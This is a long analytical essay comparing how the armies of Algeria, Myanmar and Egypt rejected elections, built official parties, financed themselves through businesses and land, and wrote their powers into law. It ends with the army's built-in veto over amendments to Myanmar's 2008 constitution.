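Tonkin is more convincing on the dates, since the junta announced the new condition well before anyone voted. But it broke the new promise too. At the June 1989 press conference, its spokesmen had said that neither the junta nor the army would draw up the constitution. When a National Convention finally met in 1993, only about 100 of its 700 members had won seats in 1990, and the army had chosen the others. Military intelligence had arrested 65 of the NLD's elected members by the end of 1990.

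The generals had probably expected a fragmented parliament. A senior diplomat in Rangoon told The Christian Science Monitor that they "misread the election and expected no clear-cut winner". Their expectation was reasonable, since 93 parties had put up candidates. Foreign specialists also misjudged the election. Lintner quotes the historian of Burma Robert Taylor, who wrote two months before the vote that many observers expected the army's party to do well.

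### How dangerous was a lost election?

The experience of both armies suggests that an uncontrolled election was the greatest danger they faced, although street protests in Burma had also brought down two party leaders in three weeks. The protesters could not make a lasting claim to govern, unlike the 392 National League for Democracy candidates elected in 1990. Some of those candidates set up a government in exile, and from 1991 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution every year calling for democracy in Myanmar.

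Still, winning an election did not by itself give the winners control of the army. Myanmar's junta ignored the result and stayed in power for another two decades. In Algeria, even a parliament with an FIS majority would have had limited power over the army, because the constitution left defence and foreign policy to the president and only he could propose constitutional amendments. The generals faced a serious threat because the president was willing to let the result stand, so they removed him before cancelling the vote.

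Refusing the election result was far more dangerous in Algeria than in Myanmar. In February 1992 the authorities declared a state of emergency. They then banned the FIS and replaced most of the local officials elected in its 1990 landslide with appointees. Some FIS supporters took up arms, and other Islamist groups joined them. In June one of Boudiaf's guards shot him dead at a televised meeting. The war lasted for the rest of the decade, and both armed groups and security forces killed civilians. Estimates of the dead range from 100,000 to 200,000.

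The war also turned the former ruling party, the FLN, against the army. The FLN had gone into opposition after the coup, and in January 1995 it met the FIS and four other parties in Rome and signed a platform for ending the violence and holding elections. Human Rights Watch noted in 1997 that the three largest signatories had won 78.5 percent of the vote in 1991. The authorities rejected the proposal. The unelected army could therefore overrule parties that had won most of the vote, as long as it stayed united and no one could defeat it militarily.

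Myanmar's generals had fewer enemies to fight at once. The Communist Party's long insurgency collapsed in 1989 when its ethnic troops mutinied, and the junta signed five ceasefires with armed groups that year. The NLD had no armed wing. Having fewer enemies probably explains much of the difference between the two countries, although the army's killings in 1988 must also have discouraged a second uprising.

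Other armies also rejected election results in these years. Human Rights Watch listed Algeria and Burma with Nigeria, where the military annulled the presidential election of June 1993, and Haiti, where it overthrew an elected president in 1991. Haiti's officers lost power in 1994 when American troops arrived, and Nigeria's military handed power to an elected president in 1999. Overriding the voters was evidently not enough to keep an army in power, and the Algerian and Burmese armies also had to find a new civilian base.

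### Rebuilding the official parties

Algeria's generals started with the presidency. In January 1994 they replaced the High State Council with a retired general, Liamine Zeroual, and in November 1995 he stood for election against three other candidates. Armed groups threatened to kill anyone who voted, but turnout was high and Zeroual won 61 percent. Hugh Roberts, a British specialist on Algeria, writes in *Algeria's Contested Elections* (1998) that voters were ratifying the army's choice, since no other candidate could plausibly have done the job. The other candidates gave people a reason to vote and kept turnout up.

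A parliament was harder to arrange. The new party, the Democratic National Rally (RND), appeared in February 1997 and won 155 of 380 seats in June, with a third of the vote. Roberts describes three practices that made this result possible. Large numbers of mobile polling stations, which officials had previously used for nomads in the Sahara, operated around Algiers, where the parties could not watch them all. Soldiers and police voted in their barracks with no observers present. Most importantly, officials usually shut the parties out of the provincial offices where they added up the local counts. Roberts concedes that his evidence is not conclusive. But he watched the polling in one town and interviewed local party officials there and in another, and none had a serious complaint about the local vote, which fits his theory that the cheating happened higher up.

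The cheating favoured the RND but left opposition parties enough seats to have a reason to stay in parliament, and two legal Islamist parties took 103 seats between them. One Algerian told Roberts that the people were "mainly electing an opposition". The regime left the opposition less in the local elections that October, when the RND and the FLN together took 77 percent of municipal seats, and the outcry was much louder.

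Roberts argued that voters had more influence under the single party than in the multiparty elections that followed. Before 1989 the FLN approved every candidate but put up two or three for each seat. Any winner was acceptable to the party, so officials could count the votes honestly. Once rival parties competed, the regime cared who won, and officials had to falsify the results. Foreign diplomats judged the 1997 election by how free and fair it was, and one gave it "six out of ten". Roberts thought this was the wrong measure, because these elections were a way to settle bargains among the regime's factions.

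Myanmar's junta moved more slowly and avoided elections altogether. On 15 September 1993 it founded the Union Solidarity and Development Association, with General Than Shwe, who had succeeded Saw Maung the year before, as patron. Human Rights Watch's *Burma's Authoritarian Avatar* (2011) explains that the junta called the association a social organization because civil servants could not legally join a party. Officials pressed teachers, students and government workers to join, and by 2008 the association had 26 million members. It became a party in 2010.

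In a televised speech in March 1994, quoted in *Freedom of Assembly and Association*, Than Shwe said that the association existed to prevent a repeat of 1988. Its predecessor, the Socialist Programme Party, had been useless when crowds filled the streets, but the association could produce crowds of its own. It held mass rallies for the National Convention, and villagers wrote to the BBC about the penalties they faced if they stayed away. In 2003 its members took part in an ambush of Aung San Suu Kyi's convoy that killed many of her supporters.

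All this supports the view that the parties, unlike the armies, were replaceable, but the new organizations kept many people from the old ones. Many former leaders of the Socialist Programme Party ran the new association locally, and defectors from the FLN helped found the RND. After the Rome meeting, the FLN's central committee expelled its leader, Abdelhamid Mehri, and by 1997 it was again a pro-government party. Battera says that the military created the RND to control and punish the FLN, but the older party still had the trade unions, the peasants' union and the veterans' organization, while the RND had little support beyond the administration. Having two parties also kept any one faction in the army from getting too strong. The generals therefore could not easily do without the FLN, even though they could discipline it.

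Individual generals were replaceable too. Ne Win, Saw Maung and Bendjedid all lost office in these years, and the armies they had led stayed in power.

### How temporary was direct rule?

Both armies presented open rule as an emergency measure. Saw Maung told Burmese listeners in September 1988 that his tiny cabinet proved he did not want to stay long. Algeria's High State Council set itself a deadline of December 1993, when Bendjedid's term would have ended.

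The Algerians nearly kept their promise. The council gave up power a month late, Algeria had an elected president by the end of 1995, and a constitution adopted in 1996 barred serving officers from party politics. In 1997 the FIS's main armed wing declared a truce after talks with the intelligence service. Zeroual left office early, and in 1999 the generals backed a civilian, Abdelaziz Bouteflika, to succeed him. None of this gave voters or parliament control over the army, but the officers clearly disliked governing in their own name.

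Myanmar's junta lasted until 2011. It renamed itself the State Peace and Development Council in 1997 but kept ruling without a constitution. It repeatedly justified delaying the transfer of power, first by the election, then by the need for a constitution, then by the convention that would draft it. The constitution was not finished until 2008. Melissa Crouch, in *Pre-emptive Constitution-Making* (2024), sees the drafting as a way to contain a possible transition to democracy. The generals called their government temporary, and possibly believed it, but this was little guide to how long they would stay.

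Algeria's generals had stronger reasons than Myanmar's to hold an election soon. An elected president would make their war easier to justify, and from 1994 they depended on foreign lenders. Myanmar's generals were already isolated, so a few more years without an election did them little harm.

### Why Egypt had no such break

Egypt also had a struggling economy and, in the 1990s, an Islamist insurgency, but its generals stayed in the background from the 1980s until 2011.

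One reason is that President Hosni Mubarak never allowed an election that his party could lose. Several parties had been legal since the 1970s, but the Muslim Brotherhood, the closest Egyptian counterpart to the FIS, was not, so its members had to run as independents or on other parties' lists. A military court jailed dozens of them days before the 1995 parliamentary election, and the National Democratic Party ended up with more than nine-tenths of the seats. Algeria's regime adopted roughly this system in 1997, after a war, while Egypt's had established it without ever holding a free vote.

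Mubarak also left most of the repression to the police. Risa Brooks, in Sayigh and Toronto's collection, notes that he gave the Interior Ministry more money and status as a check on the army, which annoyed many generals. When police conscripts rioted in 1986, he had to call in the army, but it soon returned to barracks. He also curbed ambitious officers, removing the popular defence minister, Abdel Halim Abu Ghazala, and eventually giving the job to Mohamed Hussein Tantawi, who was not considered charismatic.

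Money helped the armies stay in power. Algeria's government depended on oil and gas revenue, which fell when prices fell. Egypt had the Suez Canal and American aid, and after it joined the coalition against Iraq in 1990–91, its foreign creditors wrote off about half of what it owed them.

Battera emphasizes the army's organization. Egypt's senior commanders could settle their differences in the Supreme Council of the Armed Forces, while Algeria's had no similar forum after the regime dissolved Boumediene's Council of the Revolution in 1979. He argues that factions without such a forum are more likely to intervene openly in a crisis. This is a plausible account of Algeria in 1992, but the 1990s provide no evidence for his claim about Egypt. Mubarak was president for the whole decade, no million-strong crowd gathered in Cairo, and the Supreme Council had no succession to settle. In February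 2011, when the council faced mass protests and an ageing president with no agreed successor, it took power openly.

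## 1979 to 2026: How the armies finance themselves

A civilian government can start to weaken an army by cutting its budget. Egypt's and Myanmar's armies reduced this risk by acquiring companies and land, so part of their income never passes through a finance ministry. Algeria's army gets most of its money from the state budget, which depends on oil and gas, and its share of that budget has more than doubled since 2008.

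### Egypt after the peace treaty

Egypt had state arms factories from the 1950s, but its army moved into civilian business in earnest after the 1979 peace treaty with Israel, which removed its main enemy and much of its work. Risa Brooks explains in Sayigh and Toronto's collection that Sadat compensated the army with a larger role in the civilian economy, which also provided jobs for its personnel. A new body, the National Service Projects Organization (NSPO), ran these ventures.

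The treaty also brought American money. The political scientist Mona El-Ghobashy puts US military aid to Egypt at $1.3 billion a year since 1979. Egypt has to spend it on American weapons and services, and because the sum has not risen since the late 1980s, inflation has reduced its value by more than half. But no Egyptian parliament or finance minister can cut the aid, and the US government has seldom cut it for long. President Obama held back aircraft and other equipment after the 2013 coup and released them in 2015. When the Trump administration froze most foreign aid in January 2025, it exempted Egypt's military aid.

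Under Mubarak the army's official budget shrank while its businesses grew. Military spending fell from 8 percent of GDP in 1984 to around 2 percent in 2015, according to the economist Ishac Diwan (2020), in *Armed Forces in Power and in Business*. Mubarak roughly halved public spending as a share of the economy and needed another way to keep officers content, so he encouraged the army to earn money in markets where it had an advantage. The main advantages, according to El-Ghobashy, are that the army's companies pay no taxes, control public land and use conscripts as free labor, while private competitors must pay for all three.

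### Sisi and the business of land

*Egypt's Military Landlord Economy and its Limitations* (Sayigh, 2026) reports that the number of companies owned by the Egyptian army has more than doubled since the 2013 coup, to about a hundred. About three-quarters of them, including every one founded since 2013, produce only civilian goods and services, although officers used to say that the firms only used spare capacity in defence plants. Of the two dozen companies under the Ministry of Military Production, only a quarter made a profit in 2019–20, and another quarter lost money. Sayigh thinks the main purpose of the army's companies is to give senior officers posts and keep them loyal.

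He argues that the bigger money now comes from land and construction, which other army bodies control.

| Army body | Main civilian business |
|---|---|
| Ministry of Military Production; Arab Organization for Industrialization | Manufacturing |
| NSPO | Fuel stations, food, bottled water, roads |
| Engineering Authority | Managing public construction |
| Armed Forces Land Projects Agency | Leasing state land in Cairo and other cities |
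| Mustaqbal Misr ("Future of Egypt"), founded by the Air Force in 2022 | Desert farmland, wheat imports, rice exports, new cities |

The Egyptian state owns about 94 percent of the country's land, and the Ministry of Defence is one of the bodies that must approve any civilian use of it. Since 2016 Sisi has declared most national highways, stretches of coast and dozens of islands to be areas of strategic military importance. In these areas the ministry charges investors for permission to open a filling station or put up a billboard. It can lease the land but not sell it, so the army keeps control indefinitely. The ministry also owns 51 percent of the company behind the new capital east of Cairo. Civilian ministries that move there pay rent, and army agencies receive part of it.

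The army earns fees from construction. Its agencies managed between 28 and 38 percent of publicly funded building in 2019–20, although private contractors did the work. Insiders in government and business say the army keeps between 5 and 35 percent of a project's budget as a management fee. No official scale exists and the army publishes no accounts, so outsiders cannot check the insiders' figures. Presidential orders keep the state's auditors away from the army's businesses, and military courts hear many disputes between army agencies and their tenants.

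Mustaqbal Misr shows how quickly a favored agency can grow. By early 2025 it supervised half of Egypt's cultivated land, according to a news outlet close to the intelligence service. It took over the state's wheat purchases in 2024 and gained sole control of rice exports in 2026. In July 2026 Sisi drafted a law to place the agency directly under himself and exempt it from taxes and government regulations. Even officials are unclear about the cost of its farmland. The presidency's website gives 8 billion Egyptian pounds for preparing a million feddans (slightly over a million acres), while Sisi has given a figure at least 25 times as high.

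Sayigh's earlier study *Owners of the Republic*, which Democracy Digest summarizes, concluded that the Egyptian army's share of the economy was far smaller than people commonly believe, but that after 2013 the army could reshape markets and influence investment policy. Journalists have sometimes put the share at 40 percent or more, which can hardly be right, since the private sector alone accounts for an estimated 75 percent of GDP. Outside steel and cement, few of the army's companies dominate an industry. The army has power over other businesses because it decides who gets land, permits and contracts.

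### The promised sales

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has pressed Egypt to sell some of these companies. Its current loan programme began in December 2022 and grew to $8 billion in March 2024. In July 2025 IMF staff reported limited progress in reducing the role of state and military firms, which had tax exemptions, prime land and cheap labour, according to TimesLIVE's *IMF says Egypt makes mixed reform progress, cites state dominance of economy* (2025).

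Egypt's government assigned its sovereign wealth fund to sell military companies in February 2020, but by August 2024 none had reached the market. The fund's first chief executive had reportedly resigned that June over the army's obstruction, and the Carnegie Endowment (2024) saw the failure as a sign of the limits to Sisi's power. In February 2026 a government source promised that four army companies would be listed on the stock exchange by 31 March, with share offerings to follow in the last quarter of the year (El-Bastaweesy, 2026, *Egypt to list 10 state-owned companies, including military firms, by March 31*). In May the cabinet was still reaffirming its commitment to the plan.

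In the first deal, on 11 June, the NSPO signed an agreement to transfer a 10 percent stake in 172 Wataniya fuel stations, along with their management, to a private company, Taqa Arabia. Ibrahim (2026), in *Military’s NSPO offloads stake in Wataniya stations to private sector*, called it a long-anticipated privatization. Neither side disclosed the price. The business newsletter EnterpriseAM noted that Adnoc, Shell and Vivo Energy had all considered buying the stations and decided against it. The NSPO also owned 20 percent of Taqa.

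IMF staff wrote that the "stalled divestment agenda" was putting key programme objectives at risk (IMF, 2026). They still reached a deal with Egypt in November to release the last $2.3 billion, while urging it to shrink the state's role (Tabikha, 2026, *IMF reaches deal with Egypt to unlock $2.3bn*). Once Egypt has that money, the Fund will have nothing left in this programme to withhold. Sayigh mentions practical obstacles to the sales, such as missing land deeds and inconsistent bookkeeping, but suspects that the army doesn't want to give up businesses that bring in cash. Sisi may not have pushed hard either, since he depends on the officers who benefit.

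### Myanmar's two conglomerates

Burma's army had businesses before the 1962 coup. In 1951 officers set up the Defence Services Institute to run shops for soldiers, and within ten years it had a bank and a shipping line. After 1962 Ne Win nationalized private business, and the socialist economy left little room for army companies until 1988. The junta that took power that year opened the country to foreign trade and investment and then founded two conglomerates. Myanmar Economic Holdings Limited (MEHL), founded in 1990, pays dividends to its shareholders, who are serving and retired soldiers and whole military units. The defence ministry owns the other, the Myanmar Economic Corporation (MEC), founded in 1997.

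The most detailed account of MEHL and MEC is *The Economic Interests of the Myanmar Military* (2019), by the UN-appointed Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar. The mission had already concluded that the army had committed crimes against humanity in Kachin, Shan and Rakhine states, and wanted to know who was paying for them. It found that the two conglomerates together owned at least 120 businesses. Current and former senior officers ran them, including the army chief, according to Human Rights Watch (2019). The businesses included jade and ruby mines in Kachin and Shan states, which the investigators linked to forced labor and sexual violence by troops, according to UN News' *Myanmar companies bankroll ‘brutal operations’ of military*.

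The army also received support from private businesses. In September 2017, while its troops were driving hundreds of thousands of Rohingya, a Muslim minority, out of Rakhine State, it solicited donations, and the mission published a list of the donors. The mission also identified 27 more companies affiliated with the two conglomerates. Global Witness (2019), a group that investigates the links between natural resources and corruption, stressed that revenue outside the state budget let the army operate without civilian oversight. That independence mattered at the time because Aung San Suu Kyi's party was in government.

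The mission called on other countries to isolate the army financially, but few did much until the February 2021 coup. Within three months the United States, Britain and the European Union had imposed sanctions on both conglomerates. The Japanese brewer Kirin, which made the country's best-selling beer with MEHL, pulled out. TotalEnergies and Chevron announced in January 2022 that they would give up their share of Myanmar's gas fields. The EU then put sanctions on the state oil and gas company, and in 2023 the United States barred Americans from providing it with financial services.

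The sanctions on MEHL and MEC probably came too late to do the most damage. An army needs its own companies most when someone else controls the treasury, as was partly true in Myanmar from 2016 to 2021. Since the coup, the generals have controlled taxes, Thai and Chinese payments for gas, and the budget. Foreign partners left, which must have hurt the conglomerates, but the army could pay its soldiers with state money.

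### Algeria's oil money

Algeria's army owns few companies, though the defence ministry has a stake in a plant at Tiaret that assembles Mercedes-Benz vehicles. Diwan argues that Bouteflika had enough oil revenue to pay the army generously from the budget, so he could keep it largely out of commerce and leave business profits to his own circle.

The Algerian army's share of government spending rose from 8 percent in 2008 to more than 15 percent in 2017. Oil revenue halved over roughly the same decade, but the government covered the gap with deficits and its savings rather than at the army's expense. The 2025 budget raised defence spending by 16 percent to 3.35 trillion dinars ($25.1 billion), according to Daba Finance. *Algeria's Record 2026 Budget* (Diarra, 2026) reports that defence spending for 2026 was again about $25 billion, out of a record budget of $135 billion with a $40 billion deficit.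 That is almost 19 percent of all spending.

Algeria's parliament does vote on this money. The lower house passed a 2027 budget of $131.2 billion on 16 November 2026 (The Rio Times, *Algeria’s Lower House Passes 2027 Budget*, 2026). The upper house approved it on 3 December by 136 votes to one, and the bill went to Tebboune for signature (Le Courrier d'Algérie, *LE TEXTE A ÉTÉ ADOPTÉ PAR LE CONSEIL DE LA NATION*, 2026). The near-unanimous vote suggests that parliament poses little threat to the generals.

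Officers have also made money as individuals. Algeria imports much of its food, medicine and machinery, and importers have needed licenses, credit and foreign currency from state bodies. An officer who could arrange these, or steer a public contract to a friend, could take a share of the profit without owning a company. Algerians have long nicknamed generals after the goods they supposedly controlled, such as sugar. Solid evidence is scarce, because officers usually come before a court only after they have lost a power struggle. Abdelghani Hamel, a general who had run the national police, went to prison for corruption in 2020, along with members of his family. His case shows that the practice reached senior ranks, but it is little evidence about generals who are still in favor.

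This arrangement is simpler than Egypt's, and foreigners have less influence over it. Algeria has very little foreign debt, so no lender can ask the army to sell anything. The arrangement's weakness is that it depends on the price of oil and gas.

### Do armies seize power to protect their money?

Having its own income helps an army whether or not it holds office. If the generals can pay for part of their housing, fuel and pensions themselves, a parliament can't use the budget to force concessions from them. Officers who expect a seat on a company board when they retire have a reason to behave until then. The income also gives officers more to lose by leaving politics. Officers who have only their salaries lose fairly little by returning to barracks, which partly explains why so many juntas have done so. Egypt's officers would risk losing their land rights, tax exemptions and courts if they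 did the same.

Diwan uses this to explain why armies seize power. He argues that civilians are better than soldiers at making an economy grow, because they can cooperate with business while soldiers can mostly only threaten it. So an army usually does better by letting civilians govern and taking a share of the proceeds. A civilian ruler who fears a coup can keep the army small, as Morocco did and as Tunisia did under President Ben Ali. If he needs a large army, he has to treat it well enough that it has no reason to rebel. Algeria, Egypt and Sudan did this, at first with oil money or foreign aid, and Egypt and Sudan also let soldiers into business.

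When a popular uprising threatens the ruler, democrats may promise to leave the army's money alone, but the generals know that democrats in power would have strong reason to cut it. A large, well-paid army therefore has a motive to take over before the democrats are secure. Diwan's best evidence is that Morsi cut the army's share of Egyptian public spending from 6 to 4.3 percent. Tunisia's small army, which had much less to lose, allowed democracy after 2011 and got a bigger budget as a result.

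In Egypt, though, the constitution that Morsi's allies wrote in 2012 gave discussion of the army's budget to a council on which officers had a majority. Diwan could reply that this was the kind of promise the generals couldn't trust. He may be right, but if both hostile and generous governments give the army a reason for a coup, it is hard to say what evidence would count against him. Also, most of the army's present business empire dates from after 2013, so protecting it can't have been the motive. Tunisia has also become a weaker example since July 2021, when President Kais Saied suspended parliament and soldiers barred the doors. The bigger budget had not persuaded the army to defend the new democracy.

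Diwan also argues that the rulers armies remove have usually placed loyal businessmen, or cronies, at the top of the economy, partly so that no large private company can fund the opposition. After a coup, the generals need to do the same with their own people. Sisi targeted the main businessmen of the old regime, as did Ahmed Gaid Salah, the Algerian army chief who forced out Bouteflika in 2019. Police arrested Ali Haddad, a construction magnate who had led the main employers' association, before Bouteflika resigned.

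This fits Algeria well and Egypt only partly. Sayigh and Toronto add that North African armies have favored new cronies while removing old ones, but in Egypt some of the old ones came back. Hisham Talaat Moustafa, a property developer whom Sayigh describes as a go-between for the army, Sisi and the United Arab Emirates, represented the ruling party in the upper house under Mubarak. In Myanmar, many of the businessmen who had grown rich under the previous junta did not need to change sides in 2021.

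### Rivalry and slow growth

Business can also set parts of an army against one another. Mustaqbal Misr has taken over land, lakes and livestock projects from the NSPO. It also displaced Sons of Sinai as Egypt's main channel for rice exports. Sayigh thinks that company's owner, Ibrahim al-Argany, probably represents the commercial interests of Military Intelligence. The branches of the armed forces have reportedly divided stretches of highway among themselves, each collecting unrecorded payments from investors. So far the president has settled these contests, and none has led to an open split.

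Self-financing turned out worse in Sudan, where President Omar al-Bashir pushed the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group he had created to control Darfur, to fund itself through business, including smuggling gold and weapons. Diwan noted in 2020 that the group was expanding these businesses. Its own income had made it independent of both the civilian budget and the regular army, and in April 2023 it went to war with the army.

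The army's businesses also hurt the wider economy. Diwan reports that private investment in Egypt fell to 6 percent of GDP as the army's role expanded. The pandemic and the wars in Ukraine and Iran contributed to the fall, but so did the army, because few investors want to compete with a firm that pays no tax and whose owner controls the permits. Sayigh writes that the army's projects absorb bank credit that private companies could have used, and often produce things that few people need. By mid-2024 Egypt had 49 new cities, most of them built under military management, with a combined population of only 1.7 million.

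Egyptian civilians therefore can't easily cut the army's income, but it depends heavily on foreign money. Sayigh estimates that Egypt received about $200 billion in loans, grants and politically motivated investment between 2013 and 2024, mostly from Gulf states and international lenders, and another $87 billion, some of it only pledged, in 2024–25. Those sums include $35 billion from the United Arab Emirates for one resort development on the Mediterranean coast. In his summary, "The government borrows and repays, the president and the military spend." Debt service takes 64 percent of state spending in the proposed budget for 2026–27.

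## 1999 to 2011: Civilian presidents and powers written into law

Officers with companies, land and a safe share of the budget had a lot to lose if the wrong person became president. Myanmar's junta did not face this risk in 1999 because it ruled without a president. Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, was a former air force commander. Algeria's generals, after seven years of war, wanted a civilian president who would leave the army alone.

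Over the next twelve years, the presidents of Algeria and Egypt governed through mostly unwritten understandings with their senior officers. Myanmar's generals wrote nearly all their powers into the 2008 constitution and then let a retired general form a civilian government.

### Algeria: a president who bargained

The army passed over Abdelaziz Bouteflika for the presidency in 1979. It offered him the post in January 1994, but he refused because the generals would not accept his terms. When they turned to him again five years later, he still appealed to them because he was a civilian, foreign governments knew him from his years as foreign minister, and he had played no part in the war.

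Bouteflika's six opponents in the April 1999 election withdrew on the eve of the vote, complaining that officials were already falsifying it, and he won with an official 74 percent. He therefore took office with little claim to the presidency beyond the generals' support. He said publicly that he would not be three-quarters of a president.

The generals could install or remove a president, but they feared prosecution for what their troops had done in the war. In April 2001 Khaled Nezzar, the defence minister during the 1992 coup, hurriedly left Paris after Algerians there filed complaints of torture against him. Bouteflika could offer respectability abroad and an amnesty at home. A 1999 law let Islamist fighters surrender in return for reduced sentences or none. After a second referendum, a February 2006 decree barred Algerian courts from hearing complaints against the security forces. It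 also threatened up to five years in prison for anyone who used the memory of the war to damage the state or the reputation of its agents. This legal protection for officers was the only written part of an arrangement that otherwise rested on custom.

Bouteflika strengthened his position by exploiting disagreements among the generals. Before the 2004 election the chief of staff, Mohamed Lamari, declared the army neutral, and Algerians generally took this as support for Ali Benflis, a former prime minister who led the FLN. The intelligence chief, Mohamed Mediène, preferred Bouteflika. Bouteflika won 85 percent of the vote and Benflis 6 percent. Lamari resigned that summer, and Bouteflika replaced him with Ahmed Gaid Salah, a general Lamari had reportedly wanted retired. In November 2008 parliament abolished the two-term limit by 500 votes to 21, and Bouteflika won a third term the next spring.

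He still could not ignore Mediène, who had run the intelligence service since 1990. In January 2010 the service's investigators exposed corrupt contracts at Sonatrach, the state oil company. The energy minister, an old friend of the president, lost his post that May.

Battera says the army's attitude to civilian institutions changed with Bouteflika's arrival, and the events of 2004 support him. The generals disagreed about who should be president, and the general on the losing side retired, whereas in 1992 they had removed the president and cancelled an election. But voters and parliament had very little to do with the outcome either time.

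### Egypt: the party and the police

Mubarak did not need to make this kind of bargain, because he had come up through the armed forces himself. In a January 2005 article in The Christian Science Monitor, *To reform broader Middle East, get leaders to trade in epaulets*, the political scientist Steven Cook called the link between the presidency and the officer corps the "fulcrum of the political system". Every president since 1952 had been an officer.

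The connection let the army stay out of daily politics. The National Democratic Party selected candidates and distributed favors. The police watched the opposition under an emergency law in force since 1981, and from 1992 Mubarak also sent civilians to military courts. Retired generals governed many of the provinces. Serving officers had little contact with the public, and the contact they had was often to their advantage. During the bread shortages of March 2008, Mubarak ordered the army to bake more bread. A few weeks later, it was the police who fought textile workers in the Nile Delta town of Mahalla.

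The succession was the weak point, because Mubarak turned 80 in 2008 and had never appointed a vice-president. His son Gamal, a former banker, had run the ruling party's policy committee since 2002, and several of Gamal's business allies joined the cabinet in 2004. Gamal would have been the first president from outside the armed forces. In the same article, Cook wrote that nobody knew how senior commanders would respond to an attempt to cut the link between the presidency and the officers.

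### Steven Cook's theory

Steven Cook's *Ruling But Not Governing* (2007) is the best-known attempt to explain why officers would prefer such arrangements. It compares Egypt and Algeria with Turkey, where elected politicians were by then reducing the army's influence.

Cook argues that periods of direct military rule left behind strong presidents, weak parliaments, security courts and emergency laws. The soldiers are the regime's outer defence, but on most days it depends on these institutions, so officers can withdraw from government and concentrate on a small number of interests. Cook calls the areas where they keep their autonomy "military enclaves". In his Monitor article, he describes these interests in Egypt, where commanders welcomed economic growth, which helped the army's own companies, but would not risk reforms that might cause unrest. Officers accepted new parties and a freer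 press, but not a real change in who held power. In *The Unspoken Power*, an earlier Brookings paper, Cook explains that this is because commanders' outlook, duties and livelihood all depend on a particular political order.

Civilians handle everything else and take the blame. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn published a version of this argument that cites the trouble Argentina's junta had with day-to-day government in the early 1980s. Elections, parties and newspapers satisfy some of the demand for participation without changing who holds power.

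The theory's greatest strength is that it explains why Algeria and Egypt became more open in the 2000s without becoming more democratic. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Militaries in the Middle East*, a summary of the book, dozens of parties competed for seats in Algeria's parliament and opposition newspapers multiplied in Egypt, yet neither country was in transition to democracy. Cook also predicts that the regime will tolerate its opponents until they come close to something it cannot give up, and then repress them.

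Egypt followed that rule. The Muslim Brotherhood won 17 seats in parliament in 2000, and the regime tolerated it. In late 2005 the Brotherhood won 88, about a fifth of the seats. The government then postponed local elections, made it harder for the organization to become legal, arrested many of its members and sent some before military tribunals. Mubarak's constitutional amendment of May 2005 helps to explain the postponement. It required an independent candidate for president to collect the signatures of at least 65 members of the lower house, 25 members of the upper house and ten councillors in each of 14 provinces. With 88 deputies the Brotherhood already had enough signatures from the lower house, and local elections could have supplied the councillors.

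Cook concedes that this is the main risk of ruling without governing. The officers and their allies regard elections as a safety valve, but their opponents take them seriously and use them to build an organization. The regime has to make its elections real enough to attract the opposition, then repress anyone who does too well. Dawn's article calls this a recurring theme in Egyptian politics. Each round of arrests makes the next election less convincing.

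Elections cannot relieve much public anger if few people vote. Official turnout was 23 percent in Egypt's 2005 presidential election and about 36 percent in Algeria's 2007 parliamentary election. Elections probably had more effect on opposition politicians, who now had seats and salaries to lose.

It is also hard to tell the army's interests from the president's. Mubarak had his own reasons for stopping the Brotherhood, and his police carried out most of the arrests. Hazem Kandil's *The Power Triangle*, which covers Egypt, instead treats a regime as a set of competing institutions with some shared and some conflicting interests, according to a review for LSE. That seems closer to Algeria in 2004, when President Bouteflika and the intelligence chief prevailed over the chief of staff. Cook's warning concerns opponents who enter the system from outside, but the generals had chosen Bouteflika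 themselves.

### Myanmar writes it down

In August 2003 Myanmar's junta announced a seven-step "road map". The National Convention would settle the principles of the long-promised constitution, voters would approve the text in a referendum, and an election would follow. The convention finished on 3 September 2007. Later that month Buddhist monks led the largest protests since 1988, and soldiers crushed them within days.

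The referendum took place on 10 May 2008, a week after Cyclone Nargis had killed well over 100,000 people. The junta postponed the vote by two weeks in the worst-hit townships. Officials reported that 98 percent of voters took part and almost 94 percent of them approved, figures that are very hard to believe so soon after such a disaster.

Section 6 of the Constitute Project's *Myanmar 2008* (2008), an English version of the constitution, lists the country's permanent objectives. One is that the armed forces should share in the "National political leadership role of the State". Other sections put this into practice. In the table, "vote" means approval by more than 75 percent of all members of parliament, and "referendum" means approval by more than half of all eligible voters.

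| What the army holds | Section | Needed to change it |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the seats in each house | 109, 141 | Vote and referendum |
| The right to pick one of the three candidates for president | 60 | Vote and referendum |
| Six of eleven places on the National Defence and Security Council | 201 | Vote and referendum |
| The ministries of defence, home affairs and border affairs | 232 | Vote |
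| The final word in military justice | 343 | Vote |
| Power to govern in a national emergency, with immunity | 417–432 | Vote and referendum |
| Immunity for the juntas that ruled from 1988 to 2011 | 445 | Vote |

The commander-in-chief names the officers who sit in parliament. Those officers together nominate one candidate for president, and the elected members of each house nominate another. All the members then choose among the three, and the two losers become vice-presidents, so the army's candidate always becomes at least a vice-president.

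The commander-in-chief also nominates the ministers of defence, home affairs and border affairs, who can remain serving officers. The president must consult him before dismissing them. The home affairs ministry controlled the police and, until the end of 2018, the department that ran local government.

These appointments give the army its majority on the security council. The Irrawaddy counted six military places out of eleven: the commander-in-chief, his deputy, the three ministers and the army's vice-president. The other five belong to the president, the other vice-president, the speakers of the two houses and the foreign minister. The president can appoint a new commander-in-chief only if the council proposes and approves him. The commander therefore chooses most of the people who will decide on his successor, and an elected government cannot install an army chief of its own.

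Under section 417, the president can declare a national emergency after consulting the council if violence or insurgency threatens the country's unity or sovereignty. He then has to transfer all legislative, executive and judicial power to the commander-in-chief for a year, which can normally be extended up to twice, by six months each time. Parliament stops legislating, and nobody can sue or prosecute officials or soldiers for "legitimate measures" they take during the emergency.

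In 1962 and 1988 the army had to set the constitution aside to take over. The new constitution gave it a lawful route, but the president has to sign the declaration. A vice-president from the army serving as acting president could be relied on to sign it, and one did in 2021, after soldiers had detained the president.

Under Section 59, no one can be president if their spouse, child or child's spouse is a foreign citizen. Aung San Suu Kyi's two sons were British, as was her late husband. The section does not name her, but its drafters almost certainly knew it would affect her first. Opponents could change it only through a parliamentary vote and a referendum.

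### One vote short

Officers are allotted 110 of the 440 seats in the lower house and 56 of the 224 in the upper house. Of the 664 members of both houses, 166 are officers and 498 are elected politicians.

Amending any part of the constitution requires the votes of more than 75 percent of all 664 members. Three-quarters is exactly 498, so an amendment needs 499 votes. If every elected member supported an amendment and every officer opposed it, it would fail by one vote.

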